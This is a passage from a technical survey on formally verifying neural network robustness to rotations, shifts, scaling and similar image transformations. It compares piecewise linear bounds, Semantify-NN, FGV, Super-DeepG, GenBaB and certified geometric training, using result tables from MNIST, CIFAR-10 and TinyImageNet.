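The lines can only follow a bent curve closely if the angle range is narrow. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, instead used several lines on the same side of the curve. The lower bound is the highest of q lines at each angle, and the upper bound is the lowest of q lines:

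max(b₁ + w₁φ, …, b_q + w_qφ) ≤ p(φ) ≤ min(d₁ + u₁φ, …, d_q + u_qφ).

With q = 1 this is DeepG's enclosure. In their experiments, Batten and colleagues used q = 2.

Finding the best pair of lines is difficult because it also requires choosing which part of the range each line should cover. Batten and colleagues therefore choose the dividing point first, using ordinary single lines as a guide. They place the bend in an upper bound by finding the sample farthest above the lower line. They then fit one line to each part, minimising the average gap over that part alone, though both lines must still bound the samples from the whole range. Finally, a Lipschitz search like DeepG's determines how far to shift the bound to make it sound.

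The five samples for the pixel at (5, 1) show where a second upper line helps. Before any shift, the best single upper line is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which fits the flat part of the curve but is 0.405 too high at φ = 0.7. Splitting the range at φ = 0.4, where the sample is farthest above the lower line, keeps the first upper line and adds 1.665 − 1.75φ for the steep part. This reduces the average gap at the samples from 0.105 to 0.003.

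A second lower line would not tighten the bound for this pixel. The maximum of several lines is a convex function, and a convex function that stays below the first and last samples cannot rise above the straight line between them, which is already the fitted lower line. More generally, as the number of lines grows, the bounds approach the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it. Batten and colleagues found that two lines work best for a curve with a single sharp bend. When a curve rises and falls many times, the two lines become almost parallel and are little better than one.

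### Why the piecewise method needs a different verifier

DeepPoly stores one lower and one upper linear function for each value, so it cannot make full use of two lines on the same side. A mixed-integer program can take any number of linear inequalities, so it can keep a pixel below two lines by including one inequality for each. Batten and colleagues used VENUS, a complete verifier built on mixed-integer programming, and also required each pixel to stay between its minimum and maximum brightness.

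This choice limits the size of network that can be verified, because mixed-integer solvers scale poorly, as Cohen and colleagues note. Batten and colleagues argue that adding lines is still more efficient than dividing the angle range when the verifier is tight but slow. Each part of a divided range needs its own run of the verifier, whereas extra lines need only some small linear programs and a single run.

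They tested this on 50 MNIST images for each of three networks, without dividing the range and with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Two were fully connected, with 2 and 6 layers of 256 ReLUs, and the third had two convolutional layers. The table gives the results for rotation, all with VENUS as the verifier.

| Network | Largest rotation | Proved, one line | Proved, two lines | Average time, one line | Average time, two lines |
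|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 5° | 26% | 28% | 0.7 s | 3.7 s |
| 6 layers | 15° | 0% | 2% | 1,602 s | 1,253 s |
| Convolutional | 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |

The largest gains were on the convolutional network, where the share of images proved robust rose from 18% to 50% for shearing and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. The headline claim that the method resolves up to 32% more cases comes from these results, so it refers to percentage points. On the 2-layer network, the extra lines helped little and slowed verification. The average time for scaling rose from 1.1 to 51 seconds with no extra proofs. On the two larger networks, the tighter bounds saved more time than the extra constraints added, so the average time fell. An average of more than 1,000 seconds per image is still slow for networks of this size.

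Batten and colleagues also reported more counterexamples with two lines. On the 6-layer network, the share of images with a reported counterexample to rotation rose from 12% to 32%. But VENUS is complete only for the set of images it receives, and that set includes images that no rotation produces, so a reported counterexample may not be a real rotated image. The shearing results on the 2-layer network suggest that some reported counterexamples were not real. Both versions decided all 50 images, but VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of them with one line and 74% with two. If the images were the same in both runs, at least three of the one-line counterexamples were not real sheared images, because the two-line run proved the network robust on those images and a sound proof rules out real counterexamples.

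*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), improves the piecewise method. The original program used two lines on one side of the curve and one on the other, while the new one uses two on each side. Durand and colleagues also added angles that the original had left out when calculating the Lipschitz constant. This matters for soundness because a constant that is too small can make the shift too small. VENUS also now calculates the range of each ReLU's input from the pixel lines instead of fixed pixel intervals, which gives narrower ranges and therefore smaller triangles.

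The new program is also faster. For rotations of 5°, the average time to calculate the bounds for one image fell from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds on MNIST and from 910 to 99 seconds on CIFAR-10. The second pair of lines reduced the enclosed area by about 1% at 5° and by 6% to 7% at 20°.

Even these bounds were looser for wider angle ranges. Increasing the range from 5° to 20° quadrupled its width, but for digits the area between the bounds grew more than ninefold, so the average gap between them on a pixel's curve more than doubled.

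### The looseness that remains

Lines of this kind bound every pixel as a function of the same angle, so they exclude most images that combine pixel values from very different angles. But at each angle, a pixel can still lie anywhere between its lower and upper bounds, independently of the others. Suppose two pixels follow the same curve as the one at (5, 1), so they are always equal. At φ = 0.4, their true value is 0.92 but the sound lower line is at 0.61, so the bounds allow one pixel to be 0.31 darker than the other. Even an unlimited number of lines on both sides would leave this problem wherever the convex hull of the curve contains points off the curve.

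Even narrow bands can add up, because they act like a small amount of independent noise in every pixel. If each of 784 pixels has a band 0.005 high and a neuron's weights are all 0.05 or −0.05, the neuron's input range at a single angle is about 0.2 wide, although its true input at that angle is one number.

Balunović and colleagues took advantage of this by training networks to resist noise. On MNIST with shifts of up to two pixels, a network trained only on shifted images resisted the random attack on 96% of the images, but DeepG could prove robustness for only 46.5%. Adding adversarial noise to the training raised the proved share to 77%, while the share that resisted the attack rose only to 99%. The gain in the proved share therefore probably came mostly from the network's tolerance of the leftover noise in the bounds, rather than from greater robustness to shifts.

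The verifier then loses more precision by relaxing the ReLUs. Batten and colleagues reran two of DeepG's tests with the parameter ranges divided into parts, and their results give some idea of how much this loss matters. The first column below comes from DeepG with DeepPoly, and the other two use VENUS.

| Test | One line, DeepPoly | One line, VENUS | Two lines, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 87.8% | 90.8% (37.9 s) | 92.9% (28.3 s) |
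| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 54.2% | 65.0% (239.5 s) | 66.0% (204.9 s) |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the verifier added 10.8 percentage points, while the second line added only one point. The pixel curves were already nearly straight over such small ranges, so the network's relaxation was probably the larger source of error. The comparison is not exact, because VENUS also had the limits on pixel brightness. But on the convolutional network, when the range was not divided, a second line more than doubled the share of images proved robust to rotation.

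A gap remains on the CIFAR-10 test even with two lines and a complete verifier. Random transformations broke only 5.6% of the images, so up to 94.4% might be robust, but VENUS proved only 66% robust. VENUS adds no relaxation error when it runs to completion, so the 28-point gap must come from unfinished runs, from images that the pixel bounds allow but no transformation produces, or from real counterexamples that the random attack missed.

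## Does dividing the angle range into small pieces remove the trade-off?

A verifier can also tighten its bounds by dividing the range of angles into pieces and proving the network robust on each one. The input changes less within a narrower piece, so a simpler and faster enclosure may be precise enough, but the total computation grows with the number of pieces. Papers on rotation call the width of a piece the interval size.

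### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose a pixel's value changes by at most 0.05 per degree, and this rate changes by at most 0.01 per degree. Over a piece h degrees wide, the pixel's exact range is at most 0.05h wide. If the curve of the pixel's value against the angle bends only one way, two parallel lines can enclose it with a gap of at most 0.01h²/8.

| Interval size | Width of the pixel's interval | Gap between the lines |
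|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1° | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.01° | 0.0005 | 0.000000125 |

Dividing the range into 10 times as many pieces makes the interval 10 times narrower, but it makes the gap between the lines 100 times smaller. To match lines on 1° pieces, intervals need pieces of 0.025°, which is 40 times as many. Intervals therefore save time only if each piece takes less than a fortieth of the time a piece takes with lines.

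Real pixel curves also have kinks, where the source point moves from one group of four original pixels to the next. At a kink, the gap between the lines shrinks only in proportion to h. But fewer pixels have a kink inside a narrower piece, so the total gap over the whole image still shrinks roughly in proportion to h².

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of pieces. If an image can shift by up to one pixel in any direction, the range is 2 by 2 pixels, and steps of 0.2 pixels divide it into 10 × 10 = 100 pieces. If the image can also rotate, and the angle range is divided into ten, there are 1,000 pieces.

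For verifiers based on linear bounds, a wide range can make some division unavoidable. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, proved that if one pass of such a verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. Averaging two images keeps each neuron's input within the range the verifier has already allowed for, so the linear bounds still hold. A linear inequality that is true for both images is then true for their average. In their example, the average of two images of a 3 looks like an 8. A good network should classify that average as an 8, so no single pass can certify both images as a 3.

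Splitting on neurons does not avoid this problem, because any convex enclosure of the two images contains their average, and a complete verifier would correctly report that average as a counterexample. The verifier has to put the two images into different pieces instead.

### Semantify-NN: rotation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues' tool, Semantify-NN, represents a transformation as extra layers in front of the network. For rotation, the extended network has one input, the angle. Since a range of angles is a one-dimensional box, an ordinary L∞ verifier can analyse the extended network over that range.

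Some transformations need only ReLUs. For example, after a change of brightness and contrast, software limits each pixel value z to between 0 and 1, which is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Rotation needs a more complicated layer because the interpolation weights depend on the angle. A typical weight is zero at most angles and rises as high as 1 within a very small range. Semantify-NN treats each weight function as a neuron with its own linear bounds, and the next layer multiplies the weights by the original pixel values and adds them up. Linear bounds fit these spikes badly, so the verifier could certify only tiny rotations in one pass, on average 0.627° for one MNIST network and 0.008° for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

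The usual remedy is to run the verifier separately on each piece, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting. They needed about 40,000 pieces to get good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took too long. They therefore added implicit splitting, in which the verifier calculates every neuron's range on each of many small sub-pieces, merges these ranges, and builds a single set of linear bounds from them. The sub-pieces share the most time-consuming part of the calculation.

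This helps, for example, with the product t(1 − t). For t from 0 to 1, the product is at most ¼, but the planes for products limit it only to ½. If the verifier splits the range of t at ½, one of the planes becomes the constant ¼ on each half. The verifier can then record a range of 0 to ¼ for the product and continue with one problem instead of two.

Implicit splits cannot entirely replace explicit ones, because the merged analysis is still a single pass that also certifies averages of the rotated images. In a test on ten digit images, the analysis certified nothing when it used 0.5° pieces without implicit splits. With 5 implicit splits per piece, the average certified angle was 40°, and with 10 it was 50°. With 3° pieces, the average was only 0.9° at 15 implicit splits.

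The main experiments used 0.5° pieces, each implicitly split into 100 sub-pieces of 0.005°. The table gives average angles over 200 images. The attack tried a grid of angles and recorded the smallest one that changed the network's answer.

| Network | Certified without splitting | Certified with both kinds | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.627° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.171° | 43.33° | 48.00° |
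| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 | 0.041° | 31.53° | 33.43° |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.006° | 14.81° | 37.53° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

The certified angles came within about 10% of the attack's on digits and traffic signs, but were less than half as large on CIFAR-10. The experiments targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is an easier test than ruling out every wrong class.

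### FGV: interval bounds on a graphics processor

Yang and colleagues relied even more heavily on small pieces. Their verifier, FGV (Fast Geometric Verifier), uses intervals for the pixels and every neuron in the network. It stops tracking the angle after the first step, so it can analyse each piece very quickly.

FGV applies interval arithmetic to the rotation formulas in a way that suits a graphics processor:

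- It calculates an interval for the source coordinates of every pixel at once.
- It calculates the interpolation weight of every original pixel for every new pixel. For a digit, this gives 784 × 784 weights, typically more than 99% of them zero.
- It stores only the nonzero weights, together with their positions.
- It multiplies these weights by the pixel values and adds up the products that belong to the same new pixel.

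Only the last step uses the image, so the verifier can calculate the weights once for each piece and reuse them for thousands of images.

Semantify-NN's algorithm took 33.10 seconds to compute interval bounds for a batch of 256 rotated digits, and FGV took 0.0029 seconds. Much of this difference comes from the algorithm rather than the hardware. When Yang and colleagues ran FGV on an ordinary processor, one image at a time, the batch took 0.25 seconds, which is still more than 130 times as fast as Semantify-NN.

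For digits rotated by up to 30°, FGV used 240 pieces of 0.25° and took 0.45 milliseconds per image. A combination of shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness required 16,384 pieces, even though contrast and brightness had only one piece each, and took 24 milliseconds per image. The time per piece was similar, at 1.5 to 1.9 microseconds, so the total time depended almost entirely on the number of pieces.

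FGV's boxes are wider than the smallest possible boxes because interval arithmetic treats the interpolation weights as independent. Rotation doesn't change pixel values in a uniformly grey area, but if the source point can move by small amounts d horizontally and e vertically, the intervals for the four weights still have a total width of about 2(d + e). For CIFAR-10 rotations, Yang and colleagues measured an average pixel interval of 0.0000538 during certification, which is about 0.27 per degree at the 0.0002° interval size that Cohen and colleagues list for this test. A uniform image of average brightness would give nearly the same figure, so most of the width probably comes from this error. The error shrinks in proportion to the size of the piece, as the true range does.

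### Splitting only where it helps

Dividing the range into uniform pieces wastes time on angles where a wider piece would be enough. A conference reviewer of DeepG therefore suggested splitting further only where verification failed.

A well-placed split can help a lot. For the pixel at (5, 1), a single lower line leaves an average gap of 0.09 at the five samples. If the verifier splits the range at 0.4 radians and fits a separate line to each half, the average gap falls to 0.008.

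Balunović and colleagues replied that they had considered such schemes but had not found a rule for choosing splits that noticeably improved on uniform pieces. In an early version of their experiment with CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, doubling the number of uniform pieces raised the share proved from 51.5% to 72%. An attack showed that this share could be at most 73%.

A more general form of selective splitting divides the range of an intermediate value in the calculation. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which can split the input of any nonlinear function, including sines and products. Before verification, GenBaB finds the splitting points that leave the smallest area between the linear bounds and stores them in a table. During verification, it estimates which split would improve the final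 bound most.

On a small CIFAR-10 network with sine activations, GenBaB raised the number of hard instances proved from 4 to 60 out of 100. It also proved 22 of 23 properties of a power-grid model that contains sines, products and squares, and an attack found a counterexample for the remaining one. Rotation involves the same kinds of operations, but Shi and colleagues tested L∞ perturbations and the power-grid model, not rotations. For a single angle, GenBaB might add little to splitting the angle itself, which already narrows the range of every later value.

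### Super-DeepG: faster lines

Cohen and colleagues kept DeepG's lines but calculated them differently. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's linear programs and step-by-step search with calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels in parallel.

To fit a lower line, Cohen and colleagues use the fact that an optimal line always touches at least one sample. Suppose the line touches the sample at angle φⱼ, where the pixel's value is pⱼ. Only its slope w is then unknown. To stay below another sample, the line must satisfy

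w ≤ (pₖ − pⱼ)/(φₖ − φⱼ) if φₖ is larger than φⱼ,

w ≥ (pₖ − pⱼ)/(φₖ − φⱼ) if φₖ is smaller than φⱼ.

These inequalities give a largest and a smallest allowed slope. The line that is highest at the average sampled angle has the smallest average gap, so the best slope is the largest allowed if φⱼ is below that average and the smallest allowed if φⱼ is above it. Super-DeepG finds this line for every sample and keeps the best one.

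For the pixel at (5, 1), a line through the sample at 0.1 radians must have a slope of at most −0.90 to stay below the other four samples. Using −0.90 gives 1.07 − 0.90φ, the same line that the linear program finds. A line through the sample at 0.4 would need a slope of at least −0.2 to stay below the samples on its left and at most −1.6 to stay below those on its right, so no line through that sample stays below all the others.

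The next task is to measure how far the line overshoots the curve between the samples. In DeepG's search, each step depends on the one before. Super-DeepG instead divides the piece into N equal parts and measures the overshoot at the centre of each. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the overshoot, the overshoot elsewhere in a part can exceed its value at the centre by at most

L × width/(2N).

To keep this error below a tolerance ε, the number of parts N must be at least L × width/(2ε). For digits, Cohen and colleagues used L = 29 per radian. A 1° piece is about 0.0175 radians wide, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about 250 parts. The grid may require more calculations than the search, but the graphics processor can do them all at once. Super-DeepG also calculates a separate Lipschitz constant for each part, which reduces the correction further.

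Both calculations grow quickly with the number of parameters. With two parameters, each bound is a plane through three samples, and Super-DeepG tries every group of three. There are 120 groups for 10 samples and about 166 million for 1,000. A grid with 250 parts per parameter has 62,500 cells for two parameters and 3.9 billion for four.

### How much faster is it?

Cohen and colleagues ran both tools on DeepG's networks and 100 test images. The percentages below are out of all the images, including misclassified ones.

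| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Interval size | Proved, DeepG | Proved, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98% | 6° | 86% | 86% | 48.38 s | 0.13 s |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98% | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shift of 1 pixel | 99% | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74% | 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 1.90 s |
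| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 79% | 1% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.20 s |

For rotation alone on these small networks, dividing the angle range into 60 pieces was enough to prove robustness for every correctly classified digit image. On the CIFAR-10 rotation test, both tools left at most one image undecided.

The difference in speed is harder to interpret because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor, while Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG was slower on their machine than in the original paper. Yang and colleagues also timed DeepG on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° and reported 78.18 seconds per image, with the same 65% proved. The two groups used different hardware and may have used different settings.

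The running time also depends on the number of samples. Super-DeepG's 1.90 seconds on CIFAR-10 used 10 samples per pixel. With 1,000 samples, it took 7.58 seconds and proved the same share. That is 315 times as fast as DeepG ran on Cohen and colleagues' machine, but only about 10 times as fast as Yang and colleagues reported.

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from analysing the network on a graphics processor rather than from the new way of fitting lines. Balunović and colleagues reported that fitting the lines for one piece typically took a few seconds, while analysing a moderately sized network took about 50 seconds. Once the network analysis takes a fraction of a second, a few seconds of line fitting would take up most of the running time, so the new fitting method becomes necessary.

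For digit rotations, Cohen and colleagues found that using more than 10 samples brought no significant gain in precision, and increasing N from 250 to 25,000 helped only slightly. Smaller pieces helped much more because the curve is straighter over a smaller range of angles, whereas extra samples and a finer grid don't change its shape.

### More pieces or better bounds?

For digit rotations of up to 30°, split into 6° pieces, the piecewise linear method of Batten and colleagues proved 91% of the images robust in 28.3 seconds each. With the same settings, Super-DeepG proved 86% robust in 1.14 seconds each. With 1° pieces and lighter settings, Super-DeepG proved 98% robust in 0.40 seconds.

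Cohen and colleagues took the piecewise figures from the published paper because they could not run its mixed-integer solver, so the times come from different machines. The comparison also doesn't include the piecewise method on 1° pieces, which might reach 98% as well. At 2.83 seconds per piece, 60 pieces would take almost three minutes, but smaller pieces are usually easier to verify, so the actual time could be lower. In this test, using more pieces made up for a weaker enclosure and an incomplete verifier, and took much less time.

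FGV uses even simpler bounds and far more pieces. The next table compares it with Super-DeepG on networks that were not trained for either verifier. TinyImageNet is a set of small photos in 200 classes. For FGV, the table shows the finest division for which verification finished.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | FGV: pieces | FGV: proved | FGV: time | Super-DeepG: pieces | Super-DeepG: proved | Super-DeepG: time |
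|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98% | 240,000 | 70% | 28 s | 60 | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74% | 10 million | 23% | 443 s | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 79% | 4 million | 24% | 166 s | 2 | 75% | 0.20 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 59% | 50,000 | 10% | about 10 s | 500 | 18% | 3.73 s |
| TinyImageNet, scaling 2% | 59% | 67,000 | 35% | 24 s | 200 | 36% | 4.34 s |
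| TinyImageNet, shearing 2% | 59% | 50,000 | 47% | 11 s | 134 | 48% | 3.16 s |

On CIFAR-10 rotations, Super-DeepG took about 0.095 seconds per piece and FGV about 44 microseconds. FGV could therefore process about 2,100 pieces in the time Super-DeepG took for one, yet it proved far fewer images robust. Yang and colleagues designed FGV for networks trained to suit interval bounds, and it is much more effective on those.

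Super-DeepG's advantage is smaller on TinyImageNet. For scaling and shearing, FGV came within one percentage point of Super-DeepG, although it took longer. For rotation, FGV ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues tried 100,000 pieces. This limit comes from the implementation rather than from interval bounds, because a program can process the pieces in smaller batches. Super-DeepG's result of 18% is also far below the clean accuracy of 59%. There is no attack result for comparison, so the gap could come from a fragile network, loose bounds or both.

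### Why did FGV stop improving?

On CIFAR-10 rotations, FGV verified 6% of the images with 10,000 pieces, 19% with 100,000 and 23% with one million. Ten million pieces took ten times as long as one million and still gave 23%. Cohen and colleagues concluded that further division was not worthwhile. Yang and colleagues had also noticed diminishing returns from dividing the range very finely on TinyImageNet.

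In exact arithmetic, this plateau would end. The network's output intervals are at most a fixed multiple as wide as the pixel intervals, which shrink to zero width as the pieces get smaller. If the margin stays above some positive number over the whole range, small enough pieces must therefore give a proof. Super-DeepG proved 65% of these images robust, so FGV should eventually prove at least that many.

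The fixed multiple can be very large, because interval bounds add up the absolute values of the weights in each layer and ignore cancellation. Suppose each of the CIFAR-10 network's five layers makes the intervals 20 times as wide. With ten million pieces, FGV's average pixel interval would be about 0.0000005 wide, and it would grow to 1.7 at the output. That could easily exceed the margin between two classes. Using ten times as many pieces might be enough, but it would take more than an hour per image.

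Rounding may prevent even this. PyTorch, on which Yang and colleagues built FGV, rounds numbers to fit a 32-bit format by default. If FGV used this format for scaling by up to 1%, it could represent only about 252,000 scale factors between 0.99 and 1.01. Cohen and colleagues divided that range into four million pieces. Most of them would begin and end at the same stored number, but some would span a full rounding step, however small the pieces were meant to be. An image counts as proved only if every piece succeeds, so the widest pieces decide the result. In the experiment, the share of images proved stayed at 24% from 40,000 pieces to four million.

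The same limit applies to rotation. With ten million pieces, a source point near the edge of a CIFAR-10 image moves by about half a rounding step within one piece. Coordinate rounding does not explain why FGV's share on digits stayed at 70% when Cohen and colleagues went from 24,000 pieces to 240,000, because points near the edge still moved by about 60 rounding steps within each of the smaller pieces. The cause is unclear, but it might be errors inside the network or differences between the two programs.

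The result also depends on the network, so the 23% is not a general limit on FGV. Yang and colleagues proved a different CIFAR-10 network robust to rotations of up to 10° on 38.8% of the images. They had trained this network with adversarial noise and rotated images but without interval bounds.

Rounding can prevent a proof, and it can also make one unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that sound verifiers usually bound an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. The order of operations can also change the answer. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds down, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

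Tiny pieces make this problem worse. If both ends of a piece round to the same number, the verifier checks a single image instead of a range. A safer program would round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but then no box could be narrower than one rounding step. Super-DeepG's 1° pieces are much wider than the rounding steps, so they are less exposed to this problem. A strict proof would still have to account for rounding inside the network.

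### Several parameters at once

With one parameter, 20 or 60 pieces are easy to process. Four parameters with 20 pieces each would produce 160,000 cells. At Super-DeepG's rate of 0.095 seconds per piece on CIFAR-10, one image would take more than four hours, and the larger grid that four parameters require would add to that time.

As parameters are added, FGV's faster processing of each piece helps less and precise bounds matter more. Suppose FGV needs k times as many pieces as Super-DeepG along each parameter. At the speed ratio measured on CIFAR-10, FGV would be faster overall with one parameter as long as k is below about 2,100. With two parameters, FGV needs k² times as many pieces, so k would have to be below about 46, and with four parameters below about 7. These estimates assume that each tool's time per piece stays the same as parameters are added.

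## Does training a network to be verifiable help?

The verifiers described so far bound a fixed network more tightly. Certified training instead changes the network by including the verifier's bound in the training loss, so the network learns weights for which that bound is tight. FGV plateaued at 23% on CIFAR-10 rotations with a network trained without regard to interval bounds, but it proved 63.2% of the test images robust on a network that Yang and colleagues trained to suit FGV.

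### How a bound becomes part of the loss

With two classes, the usual training loss for an image is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Certified training replaces m with the verifier's lower bound on the margin over all allowed changes to the image. The verifier's arithmetic is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the bound.

Suppose one input x varies between −1 and 1 and the margin is x + 2. One network computes this with two neurons, p = 3x + 5 and q = 2x + 5, and outputs p − q + 2. Another uses one neuron, p = x + 5, and outputs p − 3. All the neurons are always on, so both networks output x + 2 for every input. But interval bounds put p − q between −5 and 5, which gives a lower bound of −3 on the first network's margin. The second network's lower bound is 1, the true minimum. At x = 0 the ordinary loss is 0.13 for both networks, but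 the certified loss is 3.05 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so training on the certified loss favours the second.

Training needs new bounds for every batch of images, so they must be quick to compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as central to all recent leading certified training methods.

### Certified geometric training

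Yang and colleagues' method for rotations and similar changes is certified geometric training, or CGT. Ideally, its loss would average the worst case over every piece of the angle range, but for CIFAR-10 rotations that would mean 100,000 pieces per image. CGT instead draws one random angle θ for each batch and uses a single small piece around it:

κ × (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss from θ − ν to θ + ν).

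The random pieces cover the whole range over many batches. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone. The weight κ then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5, while ν grows from zero to its final value.

To choose that value, Yang and colleagues measured how wide the pixel intervals become for a given ν. They aimed for widths close to the usual L∞ radii, and used smaller pieces if accuracy on held-out images was too low. The training pieces were 0.5° wide for digit rotations but only 0.001° wide for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°.

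CGT adds little training time. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images took 6.06 seconds with CGT and 5.13 seconds with ordinary training on rotated images, although CGT used about three times as much graphics memory. Semantify-NN's algorithm took 22.81 seconds to calculate the bounds for one batch of 128 images, so a single pass would take about two and a half hours.

The table compares four training methods, using FGV as the verifier for all of them. All four train on randomly transformed images. The L∞ method adds an interval loss for a box of fixed radius around each transformed image.

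| Training | CIFAR-10, rotation 10°: clean | Certified | MNIST, shift of 2 pixels: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images only | 83.7% | 0.04% | 99.4% | 0% |
| With adversarial noise | 76.7% | 38.8% | 99.4% | 0% |
| With L∞ interval loss | 62.2% | 46.4% | 98.5% | 82.6% |
| CGT | 80.5% | 63.2% | 99.2% | 89.8% |

CGT had the highest certified accuracy on both tests. On CIFAR-10, it lost only 3.2 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, while the L∞ method lost 21.5 points, probably because its box was much wider than the changes within one small piece of the angle range.

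Training with wider pieces lowers clean accuracy more. Yang and colleagues tried five widths for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2° combined with shearing. As the width increased, clean accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.6%, while certified accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.7% and then fell to 50.8%.

They also trained a network to predict steering angles from road images that could rotate by up to 2°. With ordinary training, the average error was 6.07°, but the certified range of predictions was 180° wide, too wide to guarantee anything. CGT reduced the average error to 5.36° and the width of the certified range to 5.43°. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, gave a lower average error of 4.85° but a certified range 178° wide.

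### Does CGT still help with a more precise verifier?

Verifying every network with FGV favours the networks trained for FGV. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared CGT-trained networks verified with FGV against adversarially trained networks verified with the more precise DeepG. The DeepG results cover 100 images, compared with 10,000 for FGV.

| Transformation | Adversarial training: clean | Proved with DeepG | CGT: clean | Proved with FGV |
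|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1% | 86% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, rotation 5°, scaling 5%, contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 34% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 71.2% | 65% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 68.5% | 39% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 1°, scaling 1%, contrast and brightness | 73.2% | 43% | 71.3% | 42.3% |

From these results, they concluded that training a network to be verifiable and then using a fast, imprecise verifier works better than using a precise verifier on other networks. Later results weaken that conclusion for rotation alone. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG proved 98% of the digit images robust on the adversarially trained network, more than FGV proved on the CGT network. On CIFAR-10 rotations, the two approaches tie at 65% on the same 100 images, though the CGT network has higher clean accuracy.

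CGT keeps a large advantage on the four-parameter MNIST test, where DeepG's bounds are probably loose and dividing every range finely takes too long.

Cohen and colleagues also ran Super-DeepG on the CGT networks. They adjusted its interval size until it certified about as many images as FGV, which leaves time and the number of pieces to compare.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | FGV: pieces | FGV: proved | FGV: time | Super-DeepG: pieces | Super-DeepG: proved | Super-DeepG: time |
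|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.2% | 240 | 94.2% | 0.002 s | 30 | 94.3% | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 80.5% | 100,000 | 63.2% | 1.04 s | 1,600 | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 26.0% | 10,000 | 13.1% | 0.79 s | 125 | 13.0% | 1.28 s |
| TinyImageNet, scaling 2% | 26.1% | 2,000 | 15.2% | 0.16 s | 40 | 15.9% | 0.48 s |
| TinyImageNet, shearing 2% | 27.3% | 2,000 | 18.7% | 0.17 s | 40 | 19.4% | 0.54 s |

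FGV is about 85 times as fast as Super-DeepG on digits, but the two take about the same time on CIFAR-10. Super-DeepG used 1,600 pieces on the CIFAR-10 CGT network, whereas 20 pieces were enough to prove 65% on the adversarially trained one, so CGT doesn't seem to make a network easier for every verifier. The CGT training pieces for this test were so narrow that training put little pressure on the network to tolerate larger pixel changes, which adversarial noise does train a network to tolerate.

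The CGT networks for TinyImageNet classify only about a quarter of the images correctly. The TinyImageNet network without geometric training had a clean accuracy of 59%, and Super-DeepG proved 18% of its images robust to the same rotations, compared with 13% for the CGT network. The networks and the numbers of test images differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it does show that certified training doesn't always give the highest certified accuracy.

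### Training for L1 and L∞ together

The main early result for L1 balls comes from *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019). Its method, MMR-Universal, pushes the network towards being affine around each training image, so that a verifier has few or no ReLUs to relax. The training loss doesn't include a verifier's bound.

The network stops being affine where some neuron's input reaches zero. If that input is z at the image and has coefficients a₁, …, aₙ in the pixels, the dual norm rule gives the distance to this border:

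- |z| / (largest |aᵢ|) in the L1 norm,
- |z| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) in the L∞ norm.

MMR-Universal adds a penalty of 1 − distance/γ for borders of affine regions that are closer to the input than a target γ, with a separate target for each norm. It penalizes borders between classes in the same way. If the balls for both norms fit inside one affine region, the dual norm rule alone determines robustness, with no loss of precision.

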